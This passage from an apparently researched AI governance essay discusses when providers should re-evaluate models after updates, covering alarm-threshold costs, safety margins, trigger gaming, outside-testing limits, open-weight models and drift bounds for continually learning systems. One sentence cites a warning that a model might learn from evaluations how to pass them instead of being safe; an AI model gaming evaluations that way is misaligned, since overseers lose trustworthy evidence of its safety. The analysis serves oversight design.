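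| Re-evaluate if the score rises by at least | Unnecessary re-evaluations a year | Missed gains a year | Cost at $2 million per miss | Cost at $200,000 per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 15.2 | 0.19 | $1.1 million | $0.80 million |
| 5 points | 4.6 | 0.63 | $1.5 million | $0.36 million |
| 8 points | 0.4 | 2.0 | $4.0 million | $0.42 million |

If a miss costs $2 million, the 3-point threshold is the cheapest of the three, even though nearly all the extra alarms it causes are false. If a miss costs $200,000, the 5-point threshold is better. The 8-point threshold misses half of the real gains because of measurement error, even though 8 points is the size of the gain that matters.

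The same costs show how sure the company needs to be after an alarm. If *p* is the probability that the gain is real, *M* the extra cost of missing it and *C* the cost of an unnecessary re-evaluation, testing again is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × C

If *C* is $50,000, the company should re-evaluate when *p* is above 2.4% if a miss costs $2 million, or above 20% if a miss costs $200,000. At the 5-point threshold, about 42% of alarms would be real, so re-evaluating would be worth the money in both cases, even though most re-evaluations would find nothing.

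In practice, nobody can estimate the harm from a missed hacking ability this precisely. The company pays for unnecessary re-evaluations, but much of the harm from a missed ability would fall on other people. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore set the threshold too high, which is an argument for having a regulator set it.

Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist fixed thresholds, since these would raise compliance costs, expose them to more audits and make it harder to change products. They answer that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules on when a change requires disclosure or a new evaluation. These examples show that such rules can work in technical industries, but AI providers may update a system every few weeks, far more often than manufacturers normally redesign an aircraft. A re-evaluation of an AI system therefore has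 to finish before the next update makes it out of date.

A company can also decide in stages whether to re-evaluate. OpenAI first concluded only that its Astra model might reach Critical, the highest level of cybersecurity capability in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company then gathered more evidence, ran further evaluations and decided that the model did meet the threshold. Similarly, when an alarm follows an update, a company can run a larger test of the ability in question before it repeats the whole evaluation. If the ability is dangerous, the company can tighten safeguards while it waits for the result.

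### Gains expected before the next test

Other things equal, a company needs a larger safety margin if it waits longer between tests. Suppose it considers a score of 50% on the hacking test dangerous, expects better prompts and harnesses to add 2 points a month, and allows another 5 points for measurement error. If it tests every six months, it should strengthen its safeguards at 50 − 12 − 5 = 33%, but if it tests every three months, it can wait until 39%. More frequent tests cost more, but they let the company keep lighter safeguards for longer.

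This calculation assumes that gains arrive steadily, but they can come in jumps, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did on ARC-AGI-3. Goemans and colleagues consider gains from extra inference compute the easiest to forecast, because researchers have begun to find scaling laws for them. Gains from new harnesses are harder to predict, and gains from restricted assets, such as classified data or government expertise, are harder still because the developer usually can't test the model with them.

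Goemans and colleagues also recommend asking what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than what the model can do at most. This makes the margin easier to choose. A company worried about lone criminals could estimate how much one person with $10,000 and six months might add to the score. The same model would need a wider margin if the company were worried about a hostile government.

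OpenAI also uses another kind of margin, sometimes treating a model as having crossed a threshold because the company could not rule it out, even without direct evidence. This guards against weak tests, whereas the 33% trigger guards mainly against later gains, so a company may need both.

### Gaming the triggers

Once a provider knows which tests can trigger a costly re-evaluation, it has a reason to keep its scores on them steady. For example, it could adjust an update until the hacking score rose by 9 points instead of 12, without making the system any safer on other hacking problems. Abraham and Bucknall accept that providers could game any threshold this way. They suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders private tests, which they expect would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

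Changing the tests makes scores harder to compare over time, unless some items stay the same. An outside body can avoid this by keeping a private test and reusing its items for several rounds. But running the test sends those items to the provider's servers, where the provider could read them, so the test gradually becomes less secret.

A provider could also split one large update into several small ones. If the limit is 10 points, two updates that each add 6 points would not trigger re-evaluation, although together they add 12. To prevent this, the rule should compare each new version with the last fully evaluated version, not with the one just before it.

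### Limits on outside testing

A rule that relies on the provider's own measurements is hard to enforce, and six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied have terms of service that could discourage outsiders from checking those measurements. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking by name, forbidding use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which could plausibly cover benchmarking too.

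In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under such a clause, and Abraham and Bucknall cite press reports that benchmarking was among the concerns. The two companies are competitors, so this doesn't show that Anthropic would treat a university researcher the same way. A cautious researcher might still avoid publishing results that could get their access revoked.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour that would protect people who test systems in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. Abraham and Bucknall cite similar protections in copyright law and financial regulation, and for whistleblowers.

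If the safe harbour required testers to notify the provider before they began, the provider could treat their requests differently, so it would be safer to require notice after the test. A ban on commercial purposes would keep competitors from using the safe harbour as a cover for market research, but it might also exclude firms that are paid to audit AI systems. Even with full permission to benchmark, outsiders could not verify the component trigger, because they can't see most changes to routing, filters or system prompts.

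### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own computers, so no company controls every version or can report every change. Abraham and Bucknall designed their triggers mainly for hosted APIs and left open-weight models to future work.

Hosts could take on part of the duty. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing it. A component trigger could apply to both hosts. Goemans and colleagues suggest that companies that build much more capable systems on top of someone else's model should also take some responsibility for testing them, though they admit that the relevant companies would be hard to identify among so many.

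Neither approach reaches people who run a model privately. The developer can't withdraw their copies or add a filter later, so the main opportunity to prevent harm is before release. The safety margin for an open-weight model should therefore cover years of improvement in elicitation and fine-tuning, while the margin for a hosted model only needs to last until the next test.

### Systems that keep learning

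A trigger normally compares two versions, but a system that updates its weights during use has no obvious point where one version ends and the next begins. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative asks whether a model becomes a new version after a million interactions with users, or after ten million. It proposes a drift bound, a limit on how far a system may move from its last evaluated state before it has to be evaluated again.

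Re-evaluation has to start early enough to finish before the system reaches the limit on how far it may change. Suppose the limit is 10 units on some measure of distance, the system moves by up to half a unit a day, and a full evaluation takes six days. The company tests a saved copy while the live system keeps learning, so the live system may move another 3 units during the test. To stay within the limit, the company has to start the test by the time the distance reaches 7. It could instead pause the learning during the test, but the system would then stop improving for customers until the test was over.

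Comparing each day with the previous day would not work here. If the alarm went off only after a move of 1 unit in a day, a system that moved half a unit a day in the same direction would pass the 10-unit limit after 20 days without setting it off.

Testing a system that learns can also change it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model might learn from its evaluations how to pass them instead of how to be safe. Testing a saved copy with learning switched off avoids this, as long as the company keeps the test questions out of the live system's training data.

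The Initiative suggests several additions to drift bounds. Developers could keep detailed logs of what a system learned, so that investigators can trace a harmful change later. They could build the system so that the parts responsible for safe behaviour stay fixed while other parts learn. Regulators could monitor systems in real time instead of approving them once, and evaluation reports could state how long their results remain valid. The Initiative acknowledges that nobody has fully developed any of these methods.

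Drift bounds also depend on a good measure of distance. Output fingerprints can miss changes in capability, so an operator would still need to test capabilities on a fixed schedule, even if the system stayed well within its drift bound. For example, the operator could run a short hacking test every week and a full evaluation every three months.
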